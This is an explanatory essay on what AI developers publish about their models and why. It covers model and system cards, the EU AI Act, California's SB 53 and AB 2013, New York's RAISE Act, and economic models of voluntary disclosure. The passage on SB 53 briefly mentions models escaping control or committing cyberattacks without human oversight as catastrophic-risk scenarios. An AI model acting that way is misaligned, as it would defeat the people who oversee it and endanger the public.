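# What Drives AI Developers to Disclose More About Their Models Than They Have To

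## What do AI developers publish about their models, and when is it voluntary?

In the AI industry, disclosure means the information a developer makes public about what went into a model, how it performed in tests, which rules govern its use and what happened once people began to use it. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and IBM. Their main products are foundation models, large systems that are trained on very broad data, can serve many purposes and are often built into other companies' products.

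Many outsiders want information about AI models. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) mentions copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers who hope to check whether a developer respected their interests when it gathered training data, and customers who need to choose between systems. Developers publish more than 200 pages about some models, and little beyond terms of use and a list of updates about others. Companies publish some of this because a law requires it, some because all their competitors do, and some because someone inside the company decided to.

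### The documents

The most ordinary documents developers publish are legal and practical. Terms of use are the contract between developer and user, a usage policy sets out which uses the developer allows, restricts or forbids, and a changelog records updates to the model. These documents help developers as well as readers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which ranks 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators, notes that terms of use specify who bears liability, which helps a company defend itself in court, and that changelogs make a model easier to build on.

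The model card comes from a research paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages under nine headings, from intended use through test results to ethical considerations. They worried about models that work well on average but badly for some groups, as commercial face recognition did for darker-skinned women, so they wanted separate test results for each group. But a developer could follow the format without disclosing its training data. They wrote that details of this data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques.

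A system card covers a model together with the filters, instructions and monitoring in the product people use. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises across the whole chain from data to product, so a card for the model alone is insufficient. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted users. A description of the weights would fit both products, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair specifies which of the two each group of tests examined. In everyday use, people don't always distinguish system cards from model cards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a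 review on the forum LessWrong, calls the same document a model card and, a few lines later, a system card.

A technical report is closer to a research paper, where the developer's engineers describe how they designed and trained the model. Companies do not always write one. Meta published one for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, its flagship in 2025. Google released the technical report and model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index team's own announcement of its results.

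The last type is the frontier safety framework, a policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In it, a company decides in advance what level of capability would count as dangerous and what precautions it would then take. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework is separate from a system card, which reports a model's test results at launch. In *Path to Astra*, a notice published before the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out the framework's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability and promised fuller test results in the system card.

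Two developers can both publish a "model card" that covers very different topics, so comparing companies requires comparing individual items of information. In a comparison of recent documentation from five developers, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that Google covered training data, architecture and sustainability for Gemini 3, xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk for Grok 4.1, and OpenAI wrote the most extensive safety-testing sections for GPT-5. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time.

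### Three stages

These items fall into three stages of a model's life. Upstream disclosure covers what went into the model: data, human labour, computing, energy, money and training methods. IBM, for example, put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Data processing cost $4 million. Hyperparameter searches (trial runs to find good training settings), the final pre-training run and the work after pre-training cost $2 million each. Among the 13 companies in the index, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, published such a figure.

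Release-stage disclosures, published when a model becomes available, include test results, risks, safeguards and rules of use. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

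Post-deployment disclosure covers how much people use a model and for what, incidents, misuse, enforcement of the rules and later changes. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Threat Intelligence Report on misuse that it had disrupted. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) highlights one case from the report, a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Testing before release cannot provide this kind of information.

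A company can disclose a lot about one stage of a model's development and little about another. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published a lengthy system card, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Similarly, less than one of the roughly 200 pages in the Fable 5.1 card covers training data, which Anthropic describes as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

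Wan and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into upstream, model and downstream. Their downstream group includes usage statistics and incident reporting, which come after deployment, but also usage policies, which a developer publishes at release. This mix affects how to read their main conclusion.

### Two baselines

Whether a disclosure is voluntary depends on the baseline. The first baseline is the legal minimum, which is what current law requires a developer to make public. California and the EU, for example, both require summaries of training data, and California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Information that a company must give only to a regulator is not part of this minimum. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis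 Wright Tremaine, SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and reports on new models but to send reports of critical safety incidents to state agencies. A company that also published its incident reports would be doing so voluntarily.

The other baseline is standard release practice, the documents that nearly every developer publishes with a model whether or not a law requires them. In the 2025 index, all 13 companies published terms of use, a changelog and rules on permitted uses, and 12 published capability test results. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, so risk results were not yet standard.

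The changelog shows why both baselines are necessary. California's and the EU's publication requirements cover such things as training data, safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not a running public changelog. A company that keeps one therefore does more than the law requires. However, every competitor in the index keeps one too, so it is baseline practice and no reason to credit the company with unusual openness. IBM's cost figure exceeds both baselines, because no law obliged IBM to publish it and only one other company in the index did anything similar.

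A disclosure can also be unusual for the industry but required by law. Few companies had said much about their training data by 2025, but a developer that publishes a summary of it today because the EU requires one is complying with the law. Strictly speaking, a disclosure is voluntary only if it goes beyond both what the law requires and what the industry usually publishes.

One document can mix required and voluntary disclosures. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 refers readers to a separate compliance framework, which the company wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may choose to sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. No law requires the card's 27 pages on model welfare, which cover matters such as the model's preferences and apparent distress.

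Both baselines also shift with time and place. Seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed the risk thresholds that belong in a safety framework before California required them to. SB 53 has since made the framework mandatory for large developers, so the same disclosure can go from voluntary to compulsory. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The 857 models probably include many minor variants, which would lower the percentage, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American firms. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of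 their major launches. A detailed safety card would therefore be a departure from local practice for one of the nine Chinese developers but not for OpenAI.

### The claim that companies choose

Wan and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from their ranking, in which scores ran from 14 to 95 out of 100: "organizational choice, rather than structural constraints, drives downstream transparency." In its announcement, Stanford HAI says more broadly that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

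If incentives and constraints shared by all developers determined how much they disclose, companies should publish about the same amount. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, mention several shared pressures that favour silence, including competition, intellectual property and the risk of copyright claims. On some items, companies do publish about the same amount. All 13 publish their usage rules, which Wan and colleagues attribute to regulators' expectations and ordinary product practice. But on nearly every other downstream topic, scores range from zero to full marks. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs published a great deal, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI almost nothing, although none of them faced much pressure to go beyond the usual release documents. On this view, the difference between the two groups must come from inside the companies.

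The highest and lowest scores are the main evidence that disclosing upstream information is a choice. Midjourney, which makes image generators, and the French developer Mistral earned no upstream points, so nothing in the industry's situation compelled them to disclose. Full disclosure was also possible, since IBM earned every point. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright litigation and competition over computing can explain why the upstream average is so low, but they call organisational choice a core factor in the variation around it. They draw a flat contrast between choice and constraint only for downstream information. Because companies differ least on usage policies, that contrast rests mostly on the post-deployment items and on the developers' policies for model behaviour.

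Companies in the same industry can face different incentives, so wide differences in how much they publish do not prove that disclosure is discretionary. IBM sells to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and may want assurances about its data before they buy. Midjourney sells to consumers, few of whom could use a list of data sources. Wan and colleagues suggest this explanation, and the top three companies in their ranking all sell mainly to businesses. A developer fighting a copyright case also has more to lose by naming its sources than one that hasn't been sued. IBM reveals little by publishing the cost of a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by industry standards, but competitors could learn a good deal from the same figure for a leading model. Firms in such different positions would publish different amounts even if no executive had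 any view about openness.

Explaining what developers disclose therefore requires distinguishing three causes: shared pressure, firm-specific incentives and discretionary choice. Shared pressure can explain why the whole industry says little about training data, or why everyone keeps a changelog, but it cannot by itself explain why two companies differ. Firm-specific incentives can, because they vary with a company's customers, size, lawsuits or market position. Discretionary choice is the part of a company's disclosure that the other two don't explain. The boundaries are not always clear. For instance, every developer faces the general threat of copyright claims, while the case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion put pressure on Anthropic in particular.

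Discretionary choice can only be inferred from the disclosure that known incentives don't explain, so any incentive an analyst overlooks will be counted as choice. Comparing companies in similar positions reduces the problem. IBM and Amazon both sell their models mainly to businesses, yet IBM scored 95 and Amazon 39, so having business customers cannot explain that gap, though something else about Amazon's position might. Analysts can also follow one company over time. If its disclosure rises or falls while its customers and legal exposure stay the same, a change of priorities becomes the likelier explanation, but those conditions rarely stay constant at AI companies.

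## What are developers legally required to publish?

As of December 2026, the law requires developers to publish fairly little. The EU requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. California requires anyone who offers generative AI there to publish a description of its training data, and requires the companies with the largest models to publish a safety framework and a report with each release. New York's safety rules take effect in January 2027. Developers must give regulators much more information, but very little of it becomes public.

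### The EU AI Act

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a foundation model. Its rules cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered and whether or not it charges for the model. They do not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

The main duties are in Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which appears in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The only document the article requires developers to publish is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Developers must also write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, but the AI Office and national authorities see it only if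 they ask. Developers must give companies that want to build the model into their own products separate documents about its capabilities and limits. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

The Commission's July 2025 template for the summary calls for the names of the largest public datasets, a general description of licensed and other private data, and a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%, with a lighter rule for small firms). It does not call for a list of individual works, so a newspaper might learn that a developer scraped its site but not which articles the developer used. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) see significant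 shortcomings in the template but still call the duty to publish a summary the best available chance to glimpse what goes into models such as Gemini, Claude and GPT.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from producing the technical documentation and the documents for business customers if they make the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use public. They must still produce the training summary and the copyright policy, and the exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk".

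The EU AI Act presumes that a model can pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, run tests that include deliberate attacks on the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission must publish a list of these models. The developer does not have to publish anything further, even if its tests find serious problems, and confidentiality rules apply to whatever the authorities obtain.

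These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues think some large developers took advantage of the gap, since no leading developer had published a summary on the official template by March 2026. The maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach is now 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer that sells both an older and a newer model may have to publish a summary for only the newer one until then.

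In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the Act's application. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI safety components in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that it did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, such as images and text, as artificial, but that rule does not require them to disclose how they built their models.

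### The Code of Practice

The Omnibus did change the standing of the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". Signing a code creates no legal presumption that a company complies, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

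The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and most of the paperwork in them goes to the AI Office. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation and encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the completed form. The copyright chapter encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. A signatory can keep both documents private without breaking the Code.

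The safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is somewhat stronger. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office. They also commit to publishing summaries of both, from which they may remove details that would weaken security or expose commercial secrets. But they commit to this only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which gives a company a lot of room to decide that no summary is necessary.

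Reports under this chapter must describe how a developer uses the model, including any use in building or evaluating other models. This information could be valuable because companies increasingly use their strongest models for their own research before anyone outside has access. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither the Code nor California's SB 53 specifies what companies should publish about this internal use.

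Publication under the Code is therefore hard to classify as voluntary or required. The AI Act does not require a public safety report, and no company has to sign the Code. A company that signs has less freedom afterwards, though, because the Commission takes the Code's commitments into account when it sets a fine. It seems most accurate to treat signing as voluntary and a signatory's later summaries as partly a consequence of having signed.

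### California's safety law

SB 53 applies to far fewer companies than the AI Act but makes more safety information public. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The full text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and takes on most of the duties.

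A threshold this high excludes much of the industry. IBM's Granite 3 8B, whose costs IBM published, is almost certainly far too small to count, so SB 53 could not have required IBM to disclose anything about it even if the law had existed then.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. It has to explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with the reasons for the change. A company that fails to follow its own framework also violates the statute.

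The other public document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact it. Most of this is product information that companies would publish anyway. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps they took under the framework.

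The law sets no minimum length for these summaries and does not say which tests a company must run. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Test results on bias, privacy, bad medical advice or manipulation of users fall outside this definition unless they bear on one of those scenarios. A company may publish the summaries inside a system card, and they could be only a small part of a 200-page card.

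Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Reports about what happens after release go to the state government. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by the theft of model weights, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report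 on incidents for the legislature and the governor, but the information will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers could not use it to compare companies.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish a release report but faces no fine under the penalty clause if it fails to, because the clause names only large frontier developers.

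SB 53 may also affect voluntary disclosures. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether or not the statements are required. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Even so, a company that writes more about how it manages risk gives the attorney general more statements to check, so a cautious legal department might prefer to publish only the minimum.

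### California's training-data law

AB 2013 covers the data that SB 53 leaves out, and it has no threshold for size or revenue. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, it applies to any person or organisation that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's model could therefore have its own duties.

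*Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, required developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026. They must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The rule covers both free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. The AI Act gives developers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

The documentation has to include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with 12 required items. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists several of them:

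- the sources and owners of the data
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether it includes personal information
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it

The statute leaves developers a lot of latitude, although this list is demanding on paper and includes items central to current copyright disputes. Conventus Law notes that the statute does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism or provision on trade secrets. A developer could describe its sources as "publicly available internet data" and argue that it had met the requirement.

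Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, partly because of this vagueness. It argues that a company cannot know what "high-level", "datasets" or "data point" mean. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that California's justice department said it would defend the law. It also cites commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, who think that xAI's separate claim about trade secrets is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have complied. If those two could comply without giving away anything sensitive, xAI probably could too, but that would also suggest that compliance reveals rather little.

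Together, the two Californian laws cover part of what the state's own advisers recommended. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, named four areas where policy could improve transparency: how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. AB 2013 already addressed data, though weakly. SB 53, which refers to the report in its opening findings, made safety practices and some testing public. California chose confidential incident reports for the effects of models in use.

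### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to the Californian law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that already publishes a framework for California will probably have to change what it reports to New York's officials more than what it tells the public.

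The federal government has moved in the other direction. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main measure on foundation models. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overturning SB 53 and AB 2013 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. Much of what American law requires developers to publish therefore comes from one state's laws, which a single federal statute could override.

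### What the public is entitled to see

In 2024, before any of these duties applied, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared the transparency index's 100 indicators with six major government policies, including the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, and found that 57 indicators had no counterpart in any of them. Since then, the executive order has been revoked, the AI Act's duties have come into force, and California has added public disclosure rules on training data and catastrophic risk. The index has also revised its indicators, so subtracting the newly covered ones from 57 would not give a current figure.

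No rule in the EU, California or New York requires developers to publish what a model cost, who labelled its data, what those workers were paid, how many people use the model or how often the company enforces its usage policy. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the computing power and energy that went into a model, but they need to share that documentation only with the authorities. Publishing energy use is therefore voluntary, even though a company may already have had to calculate it.

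The table lists what a developer must make public and, where the law sends the information elsewhere, who receives it.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | California AB 2013 | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Summary of training content | Nothing | Description of training datasets | Nothing |
| Release | Nothing from closed models; test results go to the AI Office on request | All frontier developers: basic release report. Large ones: also a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Nothing beyond the data description | Large developers: information about safety protocols |
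| Post-deployment | Nothing; for systemic-risk models, serious incidents go to the AI Office | Changes to the framework, with reasons; a new report after a substantial modification. Incidents go to the state | New data description after a substantial modification | Nothing on incidents, which go to the state |

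## Why would a company publish more than it has to?

Economists took up this question in the early 1980s, in papers on sellers who know more than their customers. They found that under ideal conditions a seller would reveal everything it knew, even if no law required it. Real companies hold a lot back, so later theories mostly explain why. Each theory also implies something about what different AI developers would publish.

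### Why silence looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples by the box. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie on the label, but may leave it blank or promise only a minimum. A sensible customer who sees a blank label concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by promising at least three. A promise of at least six must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. So the seller might as well print the true number.

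Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which companies disclose their quality because customers would otherwise assume the worst. Suppose that the quality of companies runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every company stays silent, customers expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by revealing its quality. Customers then expect only 25 from the companies that remain silent, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too. The cutoff keeps halving until only the worst company has no reason to disclose, even though nobody in this example values openness.

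Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer treats whatever is missing as unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also showed that if the buyer can absorb only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported.

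This second version resembles the launch of an AI model, where a developer may run dozens of tests and most readers look at a handful. Readers who think the developer ran only the tests in the chart will be too impressed by the results, while those who know how many tests it ran and allow for the selection won't be misled.

Full disclosure happens only if disclosing is free and outsiders can check the claims. Customers must also know that the company has the information, agree on what counts as good news, and care enough to think less of a company that says nothing. Business customers are more likely than consumers to judge silence this way.

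### When disclosure has a cost

Disclosure usually costs a company something, because it may have to pay to produce or verify the information, and competitors may learn from it. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that such a cost stops the unravelling partway.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, shows how to find the quality above which a company gains by disclosing. A company of quality x that pays a cost c to disclose keeps x − c, while a silent company receives what customers expect silent companies to be worth on average. At the threshold, the two amounts are equal. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, silent companies average half the threshold, so x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

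If disclosure costs 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent and the other 80% disclose. If it costs 25, half of all companies stay silent. If it costs 50, none disclose, because even a company worth 100 would keep only 50 after disclosing, which is what customers already pay for a company that stays silent.

Companies as a group gain nothing from this expense. In the example with a cost of 10, the average price across all companies is still 50, as it would be if nobody disclosed, but four-fifths of them have paid 10 to disclose. Before it learned its own quality, each company would have been better off making a binding commitment to silence. An industry whose members learn from each other's papers therefore has a collective reason to stop disclosing, although the public and smaller competitors may gain from what the papers reveal.

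Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs every company the same amount. Smith notes that critics often object to this assumption, and it fits AI poorly because the makers of leading models have the most to lose by disclosing. In 1990, Alfred Wagenhofer modeled a similar case, in which very good news leads outsiders to respond in ways that harm the company, such as entering its market. He found equilibria in which only companies with moderately good news disclose. If that applies to AI, the companies most open about training would be neither the strongest nor the weakest.

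The harm from disclosure also depends on how competitors would respond. Evidence that a company has lower costs or better technology tends to discourage them, so both investors and competition push the company to disclose it. Evidence that customers want a type of product encourages competitors to make one too. A record test score mostly discourages competitors, while a breakdown of what millions of people use a chatbot for would show them where the demand is.

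### When outsiders can't tell what a company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that competitors could not use. In the best-known version of the answer, customers do not know whether a company has the information, and a company without it cannot prove that it has none. A company with bad news can then stay silent, and customers cannot tell it from a company with no information.

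Let q be the probability that a company has no information. The silent group contains these companies, whose average quality is 50, and the informed companies below the threshold x, whose average is x/2. The threshold equals the average quality of the whole silent group, so x = 100·√q/(1 + √q). If q is 0.25, the threshold is about 33. A quarter of all companies then have nothing to report, another quarter hide a result below 33, and customers expect 33 from both because they cannot tell them apart. A 1% chance that a company has no information raises the threshold from 0 to about 9.

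However large q is, the threshold stays below 50, so doubt about whether a company has the information never keeps an above-average company silent, though a high cost can. Doubt therefore cannot explain why a leading developer withholds a favourable figure that everyone knows it has. Smith makes a similar point about companies that redact contracts or refuse to answer questions on earnings calls, where managers clearly have the information and cost is the likelier explanation. The same applies to the computing power behind a model, since a developer must know roughly how much it used.

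Outsiders have more reason for doubt about other kinds of information. They often can't tell whether a developer never ran a particular safety test or ran it and disliked the result, or whether it found no misuse or didn't look for any.

A legal requirement to collect information can remove doubt about whether a company has it, even if the company doesn't have to publish it. The EU requires developers to document the energy that went into a model, so a company covered by the rule can no longer leave people wondering whether it has a figure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) uses an economic model in which disclosure is costly and people are unsure whether a company has information. It finds that public information can lead a company to disclose more, although the common intuition is that it would replace voluntary disclosure.

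### When outsiders can't check the claim

Grossman distinguishes claims that a third party can easily verify from claims that nobody can. For example, a third party can check which medical school a doctor attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. Customers should treat such a claim as if the doctor had said nothing, so an honest company gains little by making one.

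AI developers' claims differ a lot in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone with access to a model can test, without the developer's help, whether it follows the rules of behaviour that its developer has published. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models this way, using 2,360 prompts written by an AI model. When each company's own models judged the answers against its own rules, Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures are rough. The rules used for Google were written in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow, and the AI judges marked some models down for explaining CPR because OpenAI's rules called for generic advice and a disclaimer.

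Statements about training data or energy use are hard for outsiders to verify, so a developer that has licensed all its data struggles to distinguish itself from one that merely says it has. Grossman's solution for such cases is a warranty against something easy to observe. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds good cars, but it can pay for repairs if they break down. An AI developer could promise to cover a customer's legal costs if a copyright holder sues, which might reassure the customer more than a list of datasets.

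### Lawsuits and reputation

In all these models, managers try to make the company look as valuable as possible today, so they never volunteer bad news that they could hide. Real managers often do volunteer bad news, and Smith suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming, while others fear a lawsuit if investors later learn that they hid a problem.

Legal risk can either discourage or encourage disclosure by AI developers. A published list of training sources can help a copyright holder sue, while a published warning about a model's limits can help the company argue that its users knew about them. OpenAI disclosed a risk when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, but it was also telling customers that Astra was exceptionally capable, so the announcement isn't clear evidence of candour.

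### Heading off regulation

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. Companies first choose how much to cut emissions voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If the companies have already cut enough, lobbying is no longer worth it.

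In their 1998 working paper, Maxwell and colleagues show that companies act voluntarily to head off regulation only when organising to demand regulation is moderately expensive. If organising costs too much, companies face no threat and do nothing. If it costs very little, they would have to give away too much to prevent regulation. Companies that coordinate can head off regulation in a wider range of cases than companies that act alone.

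They tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that the American government didn't regulate at the time. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower emissions, after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. Group membership is only an indirect measure of the threat of regulation. They also think that a 1987 federal rule requiring companies to publish their toxic releases increased that threat in most states.

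If AI developers behave similarly, they should publish most about the subjects legislators are debating, and do so before a law passes. A developer might also want the law to pass. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary environmental action, including encouraging tighter standards that raise competitors' costs, avoiding boycotts and liability, and attracting less attention from inspectors. A large developer that already writes long safety reports would lose little if the law required smaller developers to write them too.

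Regulation can also affect disclosure through exemptions, such as the EU's lighter rules for open-source models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses how open to make a model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). A second company then adapts the model for a particular market. The developer gets a share of the revenue if the model is closed, while an open model brings it mainly reputation but saves it the cost of running the model for users. The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and penalizes any model that falls short.

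Without regulation, developers prefer to keep better models more closed, even if openness would do a lot for their reputation, because a strong model sells without outside improvements. A developer with a weak model may open it partway to make it cheap enough for another company to improve. Part of this result comes from an assumption that the cost of documenting and releasing a model rises with its performance. With regulation, the effect of a larger penalty or a stricter definition of open source depends on how good the model is. Exactly meeting the definition is one of the few levels of openness that can be optimal, so some developers should do just enough to qualify.

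The single scale is a serious simplification, because a company can release a model's weights and say little else about it. DeepSeek does roughly that, and it is one of the lowest scorers on the 2025 index's downstream topics.

### Imitating peers

Sociologists have a different explanation for why companies publish similar things. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Governments and powerful partners impose practices on them, professionals carry shared standards from one employer to the next, and organisations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful. A new AI company may publish a model card just because respectable AI companies do, and staff who move between laboratories may expect to write one.

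Companies can imitate the format of a competitor's disclosures more easily than the substance, since they can copy the headings of a system card without running the same tests. Imitation can also reduce disclosure, because a smaller laboratory that stops describing its training data attracts no notice once the leading ones have stopped.

### What people who write the documents say

Few researchers have asked companies directly why they disclose the information they do. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people at companies that sell AI to American local governments and ten officials who buy or oversee it. They also read 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of public agencies asks vendors to fill in. The coalition keeps a public registry of the forms.

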